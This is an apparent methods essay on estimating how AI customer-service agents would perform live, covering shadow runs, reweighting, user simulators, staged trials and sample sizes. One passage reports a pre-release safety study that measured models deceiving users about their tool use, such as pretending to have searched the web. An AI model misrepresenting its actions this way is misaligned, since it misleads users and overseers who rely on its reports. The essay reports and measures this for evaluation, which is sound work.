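Ψ is the mean squared marginalized weight. For probes planned in advance, they prove that, under certain conditions, the squared error of the estimate is at most proportional to Ψ divided by the number of cases. Suppose 30 percent of a live agent's steps would follow an early refund, but only 1 percent of recorded steps do. Those steps contribute 0.3²/0.01 = 9 to Ψ. Probes that raise the recorded share to 10 percent reduce that contribution to 0.9.

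CAD considers only combinations of situations that some policy could reach from the start of a case, because a probe can't start in an arbitrary situation. For example, to learn what happens when a customer disputes an early refund, someone has to give an early refund and wait for a customer to dispute it. In each round, CAD estimates how the environment responds, chooses a policy for the next probes, runs them and updates its estimates.

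The grid-world experiment compared three kinds of probe. With 100 recorded runs, the mean squared errors were:

| Extra live runs | Random actions | The agent itself | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.494 | 0.744 | 0.085 |
| 20 | 7.411 | 0.062 | 0.040 |
| 200 | 0.431 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

None of the three estimators that used only the records had an error below 8.8, so five well-chosen runs improved accuracy far more than refining the weighting did. But simply running the agent also helped a great deal, and after 20 runs that approach was nearly as accurate as CAD.

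In a simulated moon landing with 1,000 recorded runs, CAD's advantage lasted longer. After 200 probes, the typical error was about 4.9 with CAD and 7.4 with running the agent, on a true score of about 14. A driving test is closer to a shadow run because its records came from human drivers. With 1,000 recorded drives and 50 probes, CAD's error was roughly half that of running the agent, but with 200 probes the two were almost equal. With 500 recorded drives and 100 probes, running the agent had a slightly smaller error, though the difference was within the margin of uncertainty. Per-decision and doubly robust estimates were so unstable in the driving test that the paper's table omits them.

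All three tests ran in simulators where a few numbers describe each situation and actions fall into at most 25 types. None involved a language-model agent. The method also assumes that the auditor knows the agent's action probabilities. CAD's probes follow their own policy, so they may include actions that neither the agent nor a worker would choose, which matters more with real customers than in a simulator.

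### Estimating the value of tool calls nobody made

Another paper from October 2026, *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tries to estimate the value of an untaken action directly. This value is the probability that a task succeeds if the agent makes a particular tool call next. An agent's log contains only the call it made, not the results of the alternatives. The method is meant for training and steering agents, but an auditor of a shadow run needs the same probability.

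In a pilot analysis, the model ranked a tool above an alternative that had a higher success rate in the same context at 49 percent of the decision points examined. A confident proposal in a shadow record is therefore weak evidence that the proposed action would work.

Li, Zhang and colleagues train a model on three kinds of comparison. The first compares success rates across logged tasks in which agents made different calls in similar contexts. This evidence is real but exists only where the logs contain such tasks. The second comes from a simplified simulator that assigns a success probability to each tool and a reliability to each transition between tools, then multiplies them along a path. The third comes from a language model that generates a continuation of the task after each of two calls and predicts whether the task would succeed.

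The simulator can't provide independent evidence about unusual actions. It draws every tool's success probability from a distribution centred near the overall success rate, and bases the reliability of a transition between tools on how common it was in the logs. If one tool followed another in 10 percent of many recorded cases, that transition gets a reliability near 0.1. In a company's parcel claims, such a simulator would rate an early refund poorly because workers seldom gave one, even if early refunds worked.

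On held-out comparisons, the full model's estimates of the difference in success probability between two calls were off by an average of 0.21 on one benchmark and 0.18 on another. When the model wasn't trained on the differences themselves, the errors were 0.48 and 0.38. An error of 18 to 21 percentage points may be small enough to tell a good call from a bad one, but it is too large to predict a success rate to within a few points. If the held-out comparisons came from the same three sources as the training data, the errors partly measure agreement with a simulator and a language model's guesses.

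The method raised task success, as judged by GPT-4o, by an average of 9.9 points over the strongest earlier method across three benchmarks and two language models. Leaving out the simulator's comparisons lowered the success rate from 49.7 to 38.6 percent, the largest drop from removing any part. These results show that rough value estimates can be useful for training, but not that they are accurate enough to replace the missing outcomes in an evaluation, since an agent can benefit from a ranking even when the values behind it are wrong.

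### Checks that apply to hospital records and parcel claims

Medicine faces the same problem with higher stakes, because hospitals can't freely test treatment rules on patients. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) discusses how to evaluate such rules from existing data. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that medical records contain only a limited sample of the possible combinations of situation and treatment, and that they were produced under policies other than the one being evaluated. Both points also apply to parcel claims and suggest what a company should check before relying on an estimate.

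The effective sample size belongs next to every estimate, because "74 percent from 10,000 cases" means little if those cases are worth 71. An analyst can calculate it from the weights as

$$\hat n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

This figure can be far too optimistic if the cases with the largest weights never occurred. In the twenty-step example it is always at least 1, although the true value is 0.5. The average weight is a useful second check, because a value well below 1 means the record probably lacks some of the paths the agent would often take.

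Reviewers can also read the cases with the largest weights. In the ten-step example, about 108 cases determine most of the result, and two people could read them in a day or so. Reviewers can then ask the workers why they acted as they did. If the workers often relied on information missing from the records, such as "she had already phoned", the estimate is confounded.

An analyst can test the method on two human teams whose actual success rates are known. Suppose one team refunds 10 percent of claims early and another refunds 40 percent. The analyst uses the first team's records to predict the second team's success rate, then compares the prediction with the actual rate. If the error is large, the analyst has a reason not to trust the method for the agent. Even a small error is only mildly reassuring, because the agent may differ from both teams more than the teams differ from each other,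 and its customers will know that they are dealing with a program.

Finally, the analyst can classify the actions differently and repeat the calculation. If splitting "asks for evidence" into polite and demanding requests moves the estimate from 74 to 85 percent, the wording matters, and the company needs to know which kind of request its agent writes.

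## Simulating the responses that were never observed

If no worker ever gave an early refund, reweighting cannot show how a customer would have responded to one. A simulator generates the missing response. To do so, it needs estimates of the probabilities *p*, which describe customers and company systems, and its result depends on how good those estimates are. Reweighting doesn't need them because *p* cancels out.

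### Branching from a real case

The software replays a recorded case up to its divergence point, which the live agent would also have reached, and then carries out the agent's action instead of the worker's. A tool call goes to a copy of the company's systems or to a program that imitates them. A message goes to a user simulator, usually a language model, that plays the customer. The agent sees the result and acts again until the case closes. A rule or a reviewer then scores the outcome. Running each case several times averages out chance differences between simulated replies.

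Fully matched cases need no simulation. If *m* is their share, *s* their success rate and *q̂* the success rate in simulated continuations of the other cases, the estimated live success rate is

$$\hat L = ms+(1-m)\,\hat q$$

Suppose 60 percent of cases match and 90 percent of those succeed. The other 40 percent are simulated, and 80 percent of those succeed. The estimated overall success rate is then 86 percent. If the true success rate for the unmatched cases is 60 percent, the live rate is 78 percent. The simulator is off by 20 points, but the overall estimate is off by only 8 because just 40 percent of cases are simulated. In the fifty-step example, where only 8 percent of cases matched, the same simulator error would put the overall estimate off by about 18 points.

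After an early refund in the parcel claim, the simulation needs these facts:

| Fact | Source |
|---|---|
| The complaint, the order and the tracking page | Record |
| What the customer's doorstep looked like | Record, because she later sent the worker a photo |
| Whether the payment system accepts the refund | Test copy of the system, otherwise invented |
| Whether she wants the item or the money | Invented |
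| Whether she answers at all, and how soon | Invented |
| Whether she would admit that a neighbour has the parcel | Invented |
| Whether she claims again next month | Invented |

A single invented fact can greatly change the simulated success rate. In the earlier example, a third of customers wanted the item instead of the refund, the agent failed in all of those cases, and its live success rate was 64 percent. If only a tenth of simulated customers ask for the item, the same agent's success rate is 86 percent.

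A simulator can also give the agent too much help, for instance by having the customer mention something she could not yet know. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service simulator at the food-delivery company Keeta that guards against this. One program holds the true state of each order, which changes only when an action is executed or time passes. Another program plays the customer and receives her goal, what she knows at the start, and reactions that become available only after certain events. In one type of case, the system records an order as delivered but the customer has not received it. She disputes the delivery only after the agent has told her about it or she has seen it on her screen. If the agent says it issued a refund but never called the refund tool, no refund exists. Keeta writes these test cases from its handling rules instead of branching from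 real cases, but separating the order's state from the customer's knowledge would also suit a branched case.

### Simulated tools and a check after release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) cut real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved, for example by deceiving the user about its use of tools. After release, they applied the same measurements to live conversations. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. For one of the releases, GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

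The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts was for how often the model used the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own live conversations. Any remaining difference from the live rates must have come from the simulated environment, since an older model had not helped to write these openings. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without the error it added, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

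They then built better imitations of tools for coding agents, which can make hundreds of tool calls in one task. A language model wrote the tool results, with access to the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past calls and results, and read-only versions of network services. A second language model compared real and simulated continuations and mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6 percent of pairs without these aids and 49.5 percent with them. Random guessing would give 50 percent. A company handling parcel claims could provide similar aids, such as a snapshot of its stock and past responses from its payment system.

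These results are encouraging for the parts of a case that software controls. They are weaker evidence about customers' responses, because the ChatGPT test generated only one reply per conversation and didn't need the user's answer to it. The openings also came from conversations with an earlier AI model, not with human workers.

### ADWM, a learned model of the environment

An analyst can also train the whole simulator on records. Liu, Xiong and colleagues do this in ADWM, a method from June 2026 for evaluating language-model agents. ADWM compresses what the agent would see, such as a web page, into a list of numbers. An adapter turns the numbers into input for the agent's language model, and the agent chooses an action. Guided by the history and the action, a diffusion model then generates the numbers for the next observation by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. The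 agent reads the result and acts again. Other parts of the model predict the reward and whether the task has ended. ADWM estimates the agent's performance as the average predicted reward over many such runs.

ADWM generates each observation as a whole instead of word by word, so one wrong word cannot cause errors in the rest of that observation. An error in one observation can still carry over to the next step.

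The four benchmarks were HotpotQA (questions that require several documents), ScienceWorld (text-based science tasks), ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebShop. For each agent, Liu, Xiong and colleagues created five versions that chose a random action at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of steps. They ran every version in the real benchmark and compared the ranking by true score with the ranking ADWM predicted. One further comparison pooled two HotpotQA agents.

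| Comparison | Points | ADWM rank correlation | 95% interval for ADWM | Importance sampling | Weighted importance sampling | Fitted Q evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5 | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| ScienceWorld | 5 | 0.82 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| ALFWorld, first agent | 5 | 0.67 | −0.91 to 1.00 | −0.82 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| ALFWorld, second agent | 5 | 0.80 | 0.11 to 1.00 | −0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
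| WebShop | 5 | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| HotpotQA, two agents | 10 | 0.81 | 0.23 to 1.00 | −0.52 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Mean | | 0.82 | | −0.61 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

Doubly robust estimation had an average correlation of −0.15. Only ADWM had a positive correlation in every comparison. Importance sampling did badly because its weights spanned up to 30 orders of magnitude. Weighted importance sampling matched or beat ADWM in three comparisons, but Liu, Xiong and colleagues attribute those results to ties created when the computer rounded tiny weights to zero.

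With five points, 5 of the 120 possible orderings have a rank correlation of at least 0.90, so a random guess would reach that about 4 percent of the time. The task is also easier than choosing between two real products, because an agent that acts at random half the time is usually much worse than one that never does. A simulator can also rank agents correctly while getting their success rates wrong. For example, if it predicts 20, 30 and 40 percent for agents that achieve 60, 75 and 90 percent, its rank correlation is perfect.

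The training records came from other language-model agents, not from human workers, and none of the four benchmarks includes a customer. ADWM also needs access to the internals of the agent's language model, which companies that use a model through an API usually lack.

There is a further problem in the method's theory. ADWM steers each new observation towards situations that suit the agent's later actions. In its basic form, the probability of observation *o* after history *h* and action *a* is

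$$q(o\mid h,a)\;\propto\;p(o\mid h,a)\,C(o)$$

Here *p* is the learned model of the environment, and *C*(*o*) is larger if the continuations the model predicts after *o* contain actions the agent would probably take. Even with a perfect learned model, the method does not in general reproduce the agent's live trajectories exactly, because the formula omits the division by the recorded policy's action probabilities. Liu, Xiong and colleagues state that it does. A customer's answer to a refund does not depend on what the agent will do afterwards, so a perfect model would need no steering. If two thirds of customers say thank you and one third ask for the item, and *C* is twice as large after a thank-you, the simulated share of thank-yous rises from 67 to 80 percent. The steering still helped with ranking in practice, since removing it lowered the correlation on WebShop from 0.90 to 0.30 in a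 single run.

Even small errors in a simulator can add up over a case, just as an agent's mismatches with the worker do. Let δ be the largest difference between the real and the simulated probability of any set of replies, whatever has happened so far. By the same argument as for those mismatches, the error in the success rate over *T* replies satisfies

$$|\hat J-J|\;\le\;T\delta$$

With five replies and a δ of 0.03, the estimated success rate can be off by up to 15 percentage points. Testing the simulator's next reply on cases handled by humans does not show that δ is this small, because the agent leads customers into situations that do not occur in those cases.

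### How simulated customers differ from real ones

The best-known simulated customers come from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for airlines and shops, and its successor τ²-bench. A language model receives a written instruction, such as which flight to book and under what conditions, and plays the customer while the agent looks up and changes records. In τ-bench, a program then compares the final database with the correct one. τ²-bench also lets the customer change the shared state, as a real customer does when an agent asks her to change a phone setting. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) reports that the τ-bench customer reveals information gradually and ends the conversation only once the instruction's goal is satisfied, so she cannot lose interest and leave. Chen and colleagues control disclosure more tightly in TurnFlow, where fixed rules choose the user's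 next move.

SimulatorArena (Dou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether simulated users can replace people. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), it measures how well ratings based on simulators agree with human ratings. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulators agreed better with people when they received a profile of the user.

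Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks with the same agent, and compared them with 31 simulators. They combined similarity in behaviour, ratings and outcomes into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The table shows some of the index's components for five simulators. The last column is the average difference between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people, within groups of similarly difficult tasks.

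| Who plays the customer | Overall index | Style of communication | Sharing of information | Reaction to agent's errors | Difference in agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 92.7 | 87.4 | 97.9 | 93.5 | 8.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 87.6 | 11.9 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 51.6 | 88.9 | 76.9 | 11.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 88.1 | 17.2 points |
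| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 31.5 | 84.4 | 72.4 | 9.6 points |
| HumanLike-7B | 59.8 | 35.7 | 55.0 | 65.9 | 22.0 points |

Simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They tended to give all their information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and quietly changed course after an agent's error where people would have objected. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them than with people. But although GPT-4o's style was among the least human, agents' success rates with it matched those with people almost as closely as the rates with a second group of people did. A simulator that sounds human may therefore be no better at predicting outcomes.

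*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested the shop tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The agent did better with simulated customers than with real people on moderately difficult tasks, but worse on hard ones. Simulated customers were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

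The participants in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study were acting out an assigned task, so they had no parcel or money of their own at stake. Chen used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, of which 793 ended in a payment. A language model read the customer's profile and a real conversation up to a certain point, then wrote the customer's next message. Another model sorted the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying. Among customers who never paid, 25.1 percent of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of simulated ones. The customer seemed to be considering the purchase in 21.9 percent of real messages and 40.1 percent of simulated ones. In one case, the real customer wrote "Busy" and the simulated customer asked about the price.

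Part of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because Chen groups customers by an outcome that the simulator has no access to. Suppose 30 percent of customers refuse after a certain conversation and never pay, while the rest stay interested and pay. A perfect simulator would also refuse 30 percent of the time. Among the customers who never paid, all the real messages would be refusals, but only 30 percent of the simulated ones would be. To estimate the success rate, the simulator needs to produce the right share of refusals but does not need to predict which customers refuse.

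Weighting buyers and non-buyers by their actual shares of the 2,790 conversations removes this effect, but the simulated customers are still too willing. With this weighting, 14 percent of simulated messages show resistance, compared with about 23 percent of real ones, and 42 percent show the customer considering the purchase, compared with 25 percent. When Chen told the simulator that customers may be uninterested or impatient, the average error, weighted the same way, fell from 0.31 to 0.02 of a stage on a five-stage scale. Chen regards the remaining difference between buyers and non-buyers as proof that instructions do not solve the problem, but a perfect simulator could show such a difference too. These results come from one service and a single author, and language models assigned the stages.

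### Can human-handled cases predict customers' treatment of an agent?

A simulator built from human-handled cases learns how customers reply to human workers, but to estimate live performance it has to predict how they would reply to an agent. If borrowers break promises to an AI more often, or customers refuse to send it a photo, the human-handled cases won't show that. A language model's general training adds some knowledge of how people treat chatbots, but not of how a particular company's customers would treat its agent.

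A simulator can still rank agents correctly if customers' dislike of AI lowers every agent's success rate by about the same amount, such as ten points. This is the usual defence of simulation, but it doesn't apply to comparing the agent with the worker, because the dislike affects only the agent. It also fails when agents ask different things of customers. Suppose one agent requests a photo and succeeds in 92 percent of simulated claims, while another refunds at once and succeeds in 86 percent. If 15 percent of live customers abandon the claim when an AI asks for a photo, the first agent's success rate falls to 78 percent and the second becomes the better choice.

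Chen's data show how a simulator could favour the wrong sales agent. After a sales pitch, 45 percent of real customers seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 75 percent of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the shares were 3.5 percent for real customers and 4.7 percent for simulated ones. An agent that pitches at every opportunity would do much better in this simulation than with real customers.

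The company can calculate how large the unknown effect would have to be to change its decision. In the photo example, the ranking reverses once more than 6.5 percent of customers drop out. A company that expects 1 percent to drop out can rely on the ranking more than one that has no estimate. The company can also repeat the simulation with impatient, dishonest or silent customers and check whether the same agent ranks first each time.

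Simulation is easier to justify when the aim is to find failures. If the agent pays a second refund because a simulated customer asks about the first, engineers only have to judge whether a real customer might ask the same thing, not how many would, before fixing the fault. A simulation that reveals no failures is weak evidence of safety, especially if its simulated customers never lose patience or lie.

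### Checking the simulator against live cases

To validate a simulator, a company needs live cases that nobody used to build or adjust the simulator. These might come from a small trial, an earlier agent or the chatbot that customers talk to before they reach a worker. The simulator can continue each live conversation from several points, and the company can compare how often real and simulated customers ask for a human, send a requested photo or stop replying. Simulated customers must be able to stop replying, or the simulator will overstate how many customers finish.

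Good next replies do not guarantee good outcomes, so the company should also simulate whole cases from the customer's first message, using the same version of the agent that ran live. At a success rate of 80 percent, the sampling error is about plus or minus four points with 400 live cases and 12 points for a type of claim with only 40. Simulator errors smaller than that would go unnoticed. The company should record the simulator's forecast before looking at the live results and score both with the same rules. Williams and colleagues froze their GPT-5.4 forecasts before inspecting the live measurements, though they had updated their software after the model's release.

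The validation measures need testing too. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in a simulator, such as changing the customer's goal or making her stop early. Measures adapted from SimulatorArena detected six, and two other sets detected five and six. None of the three sets detected when the simulated user favoured one agent, and all three even gave higher combined scores to simulated users who accepted broken work. The paper's own measures detected all ten faults, but a fault counted as detected if any single measure fell reliably, even slightly. When up to half of the simulated users accepted broken work, the paper's measures of group behaviour did no better than chance at identifying the affected groups. A company can test its own checks the same way, for instance by making a tenth of its simulated customers accept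 every refusal.

Jiang and colleagues provide a rare comparison of simulated and live results for successive versions of one customer-service agent. Each version handled 559 simulated cases, and those conversations were separately reviewed for bad decisions. The live result is each version's share of good customer ratings minus GPT-5.4's share, with GPT-5.4 serving other customers at the same time.

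| Version | Passed in simulation | Bad decision found in review | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.0% | 6.4% | −4.6 points |
| V1 | 93.1% | 4.4% | −8.0 points |
| V2 | 94.6% | 4.7% | −4.9 points |
| V3 | 95.3% | 4.5% | −3.1 points |
| V4 | 95.2% | 4.1% | +0.3 points |
| V5 | 94.1% | 2.0% | +1.7 points |

The rank correlation between the simulated pass rate and live satisfaction is only 0.37. It is 0.83 for the combined score that Keeta uses, which gives equal weight to the pass rate and the share of cases without a bad decision. The higher figure overstates the agreement, because Keeta promotes a new version only if its combined score is at least as high as the old one's. The score therefore could not fall over time, and any gradual live improvement would correlate with it. The live differences for V4 and V5 are also too small to distinguish from zero.

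The simulation did not predict a setback between V0 and V1. The combined score rose by 1.1 points, but live satisfaction fell further behind GPT-5.4. Chance may explain part of this discrepancy, since few customers leave ratings, and satisfaction is not the same as a correctly handled case. But a simulator that matched one version's live results could still misjudge the next, because a new version can say things that no customer has replied to yet.

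## Small live trials that reveal what shadow runs miss

In a live trial, real customers reply to the agent, so nobody has to simulate their answers. A tianpan.co critique of shadow deployment argues that even minimal exposure to real users is better than the richest shadow run, and that a clean shadow result is only a precondition for going live.

The arithmetic supports this where the average success rate is concerned. If an agent handles 20 randomly chosen claims alone and 18 end well, a 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 70 to 97 percent. That is wide, but fully matched shadow cases left a range of 54 to 94 percent in the ten-step example, however many cases the company collected. Twenty live claims would still miss most rare failures, and a company may not want to give an untested agent full control of even twenty. It can widen the agent's authority in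 stages instead:

| What the agent may do | What becomes visible | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Act after a human approves each action | Replies to the approved actions | Consequences of the mistakes the reviewer stops |
| Take one reversible step alone | Effect of that step when a worker finishes the case | How the agent handles the situations that follow |
| Handle whole cases of limited value | The agent's own path, including its mistakes and repairs | Results on expensive cases |
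| Handle a random share of all cases | Average difference between agent and workers | Rare failures, slow effects and effects on other cases |

### A human approves each action

The agent proposes an action, and a reviewer approves, edits or rejects it before it takes effect. If the reviewer approves the early refund in the parcel claim, the customer gets her money, and her reply is a real response to the refund. The agent reads her reply and proposes the next action, so the case follows the agent's decisions for as long as the reviewer keeps approving them.

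When the reviewer rejects the refund and asks for a photo, the trial, like a shadow run, doesn't record what the refund would have led to. A better reviewer blocks more of the mistakes whose consequences the company wanted to learn. Working alone, the agent that errs at 2 percent of steps makes at least one error in 33 percent of twenty-step cases. If a reviewer stops nine errors out of ten, only about 4 percent of cases contain an error that takes effect. Those errors are also unusual, because they were hard to spot. The trial measures how well the agent and the reviewer do together, which is useful if the company means to keep the reviewer.

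Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) stress in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that human review may remain the right arrangement for many uses and that more automation is not always the goal. For agents in pathology laboratories, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a silent period, then a pilot with explicit human approval, limited privileges and a tested fallback.

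Approval rates are hard to interpret because, as Poursoltan and colleagues point out, few edits can mean either that the drafts were accurate or that nobody read them closely. An edit doesn't always mean the agent was wrong, either. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI extracted quality measures from hospital records, and nearly half of its disagreements with human staff turned out to be human errors. Someone has to check who was right in a sample of the disagreements before the company can count them against the agent.

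A company can recover some of the missing outcomes by letting through a random tenth of the rejected proposals that are harmless, such as an unnecessary question to the customer, but not a refund to the wrong account. Because the software sets the probability, the company knows that the importance weight for that step is exactly 10 and doesn't have to estimate it from workers' habits.

### The agent takes one reversible step

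In the next stage, the agent takes one kind of step without approval and a worker does everything else. Suppose the agent is given step two of the parcel claim. Its choice takes effect in a random half of the claims, and the worker's takes effect in the other half. The payment system holds every refund for a day so the company can cancel it.

In the earlier example, 84 percent of claims end well after the agent's refund, compared with 90 percent if the worker acts throughout, so the refund's advantage is −0.06. With about 490 claims in each half, this trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

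The larger loss would stay hidden in this trial because a worker answers the customers who write back for the item. Working alone, the agent would close those cases, which accounts for 20 points of its 26-point shortfall.

Reversing a transaction in the payment system also doesn't always undo its effects on the customer. The company can cancel a refund within a day, but by then she may have bought the item elsewhere.

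### The agent handles whole cases

Once the agent handles whole claims, customers who want the item have to get it from the agent, so the trial includes the agent's later mistakes and any repairs. The company might start with items worth less than $20. If the agent refunds each claim at most once, 500 such claims can cost no more than $10,000 in refunds. Other harms, such as disclosing a customer's address, are just as serious when the item is cheap.

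An agent that succeeds on low-value claims may not succeed on high-value ones. Customers have more reason to dispute a refusal when they have lost something valuable, such as a laptop, and dishonest customers have more reason to invent such a loss. The company should also compare the agent only with workers who handled equally low-value claims in the same weeks.

Giving the agent a random share of all claims removes selection bias. Apart from who handles them, the agent's claims and the workers' claims then differ only by chance, so the difference in their success rates directly estimates the gap on the left-hand side of the lemma. The company needs no overlap, importance weights or simulator. Unrecorded phone calls do not bias the comparison either, because they are about equally common in both groups.

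Each claim has to count toward the group the software assigned it to, even if the agent hands it to a worker. Suppose the agent hands over the hardest 30 percent of its claims, and 95 percent of the claims it finishes end well, compared with 70 percent of those it hands over. If the company counts only the claims the agent finished, the agent looks better than the group assigned to workers, which has a 90 percent success rate. But the success rate for all the claims assigned to the agent is 87.5 percent.

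### DAgger turns the shadow run around

In a shadow run, the worker acts and the software asks the agent what it would have done. DAgger, the training method from Ross and colleagues, reverses these roles. The learner acts, and the expert says what should have been done in the situations that result. The method has four steps:

1. The expert performs the task, and the software trains a first policy on the record.
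2. The learner performs the task, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the right action.
3. The software adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
4. The learner and the expert repeat the second and third steps, and the best of the resulting policies is kept.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how the expert in DAgger decides whether she agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done instead. Reviewers do the same when they approve proposals. But in DAgger the learner's action stands even when the expert disagrees, so the next situation includes the consequences of the mistake.

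Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game whose track floats in space. A learner trained only on a human's laps kept falling off. More laps did not help because they were all alike and included no examples of recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the learner no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., a learner trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped well before reaching them, so the record contained no examples of getting free.

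DAgger is a training method, but a company can also use its labels just to measure how often the agent errs in the situations it reaches itself. The earlier agent had error rates of 2 percent on the worker's path and 50 percent after opening the wrong order. If 15 percent of its live steps come after that mistake, its live error rate is 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 50, or about 9 percent, compared with the 2 percent that a stepwise shadow run would measure.

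The 9 percent is the error rate *ε* in the smaller limit on added cost, *uTε*. The labels do not provide *u*, the most that a single error can cost, and they may be wrong because each is the expert's opinion about a step. The outcomes of the live cases are a check on both *u* and the labels.

Labelling takes a lot of the expert's time. The racing game needed about 1,000 labels in each of 20 rounds, which is little more than an hour of steering at five labels a second. A claims worker who needs a minute to read the history and choose an action would take 333 hours to produce the same 20,000 labels. For evaluation alone, 1,000 labels, or 17 hours of work, would be enough to measure an error rate of 9 percent to within about two points, or somewhat less precisely if errors cluster within cases.

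Mistakes in a live trial also affect customers. A customer who receives the wrong item has to send it back, whereas the kart in the game returns to the middle of the track after a fall. A company can limit this harm by collecting labels in a simulator first, or only on low-value claims. Ross and colleagues also let the expert take some of the actions in early rounds. In Super Mario Bros., halving the expert's share each round worked slightly better than leaving the learner in charge from the second round on. Reducing it by only a tenth each round made learning much slower.

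### How many cases a trial needs

If workers resolve a share *p₁* of claims and the agent a share *p₂*, the number of claims needed in each group is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, so the trial detects a real difference of this size four times out of five.

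| Workers' success rate | Agent's success rate | Claims per group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 200 |
| 90% | 85% | 680 |
| 90% | 87% | 1,800 |
| 90% | 89% | 14,700 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many claims. With 1,000 claims a week split equally, a trial that can detect a fall from 90 to 87 percent takes about three and a half weeks. If the agent gets only a tenth of the claims, the trial takes nearly 11 weeks. The agent then handles about 1,100 claims, 700 fewer than with an equal split, so fewer customers risk getting worse service.

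A result that is not statistically significant does not show that the agent is as good as the workers. If the workers score 90 percent and the agent 89 percent in the trial with 1,800 claims per group, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from three points worse to one point better, so the fall the company feared is still just possible.

Severe failures need a different calculation. If they occur independently at a rate *p*, the probability of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.1 percent, this drops below 5 percent at 2,995 cases, so about 3,000 cases without a severe failure put the rate below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. At 1,000 claims a week, that could still mean almost one severe failure a week. If one occurs during the trial, the company needs about 4,700 cases in total to reach the same conclusion. Cases in which a human approved every action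 do not count, because the reviewer may have prevented a failure.

Repeat customers raise both required numbers of claims. Three claims from one customer carry less information than claims from three customers, because the same person may be equally patient, forgetful or dishonest each time. If each customer stays in the same group throughout, the required number of claims is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, the same kind of factor that applies to the variance of correlated errors. Here *m* is the number of claims per customer and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. With three claims per customer and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.6, so the comparison needs about 2,800 claims per group and the test for severe failures about 4,800. In the extreme case, a failure affects either all of a customer's claims or none, perhaps because the agent cannot read her address. The test for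 severe failures then needs 3,000 customers, with 9,000 claims, because additional claims from the same customer add no information.

An agent may change before a trial of it can finish. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that teams consider revalidating a system after changes to its model, prompts, knowledge sources or permissions. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that conventional randomised trials suit clinical AI poorly because they are slow and assume a fixed system. A company that changes its agent every two weeks would never finish an 11-week trial of one version. It can still compare workers with whatever version is current, but 3,000 cases without a failure are weak evidence of the reliability of a version that handled only the last 200.

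### Assigning customers, teams or weeks

The calculations for single claims assume that one claim does not affect another. When claims share stock or staff, or when news of one claim influences another, the agent's actions also affect the workers' group. The company then has to randomly assign units larger than a single claim, chosen according to how the effect spreads.

If customers learn from their earlier contacts, the software should assign each customer to one group and keep her there. Otherwise, she might use what she learned from the agent when dealing with a worker. Assigning each claim separately would require fewer claims, though, because the same customer would appear in both groups and her habits would partly cancel out.

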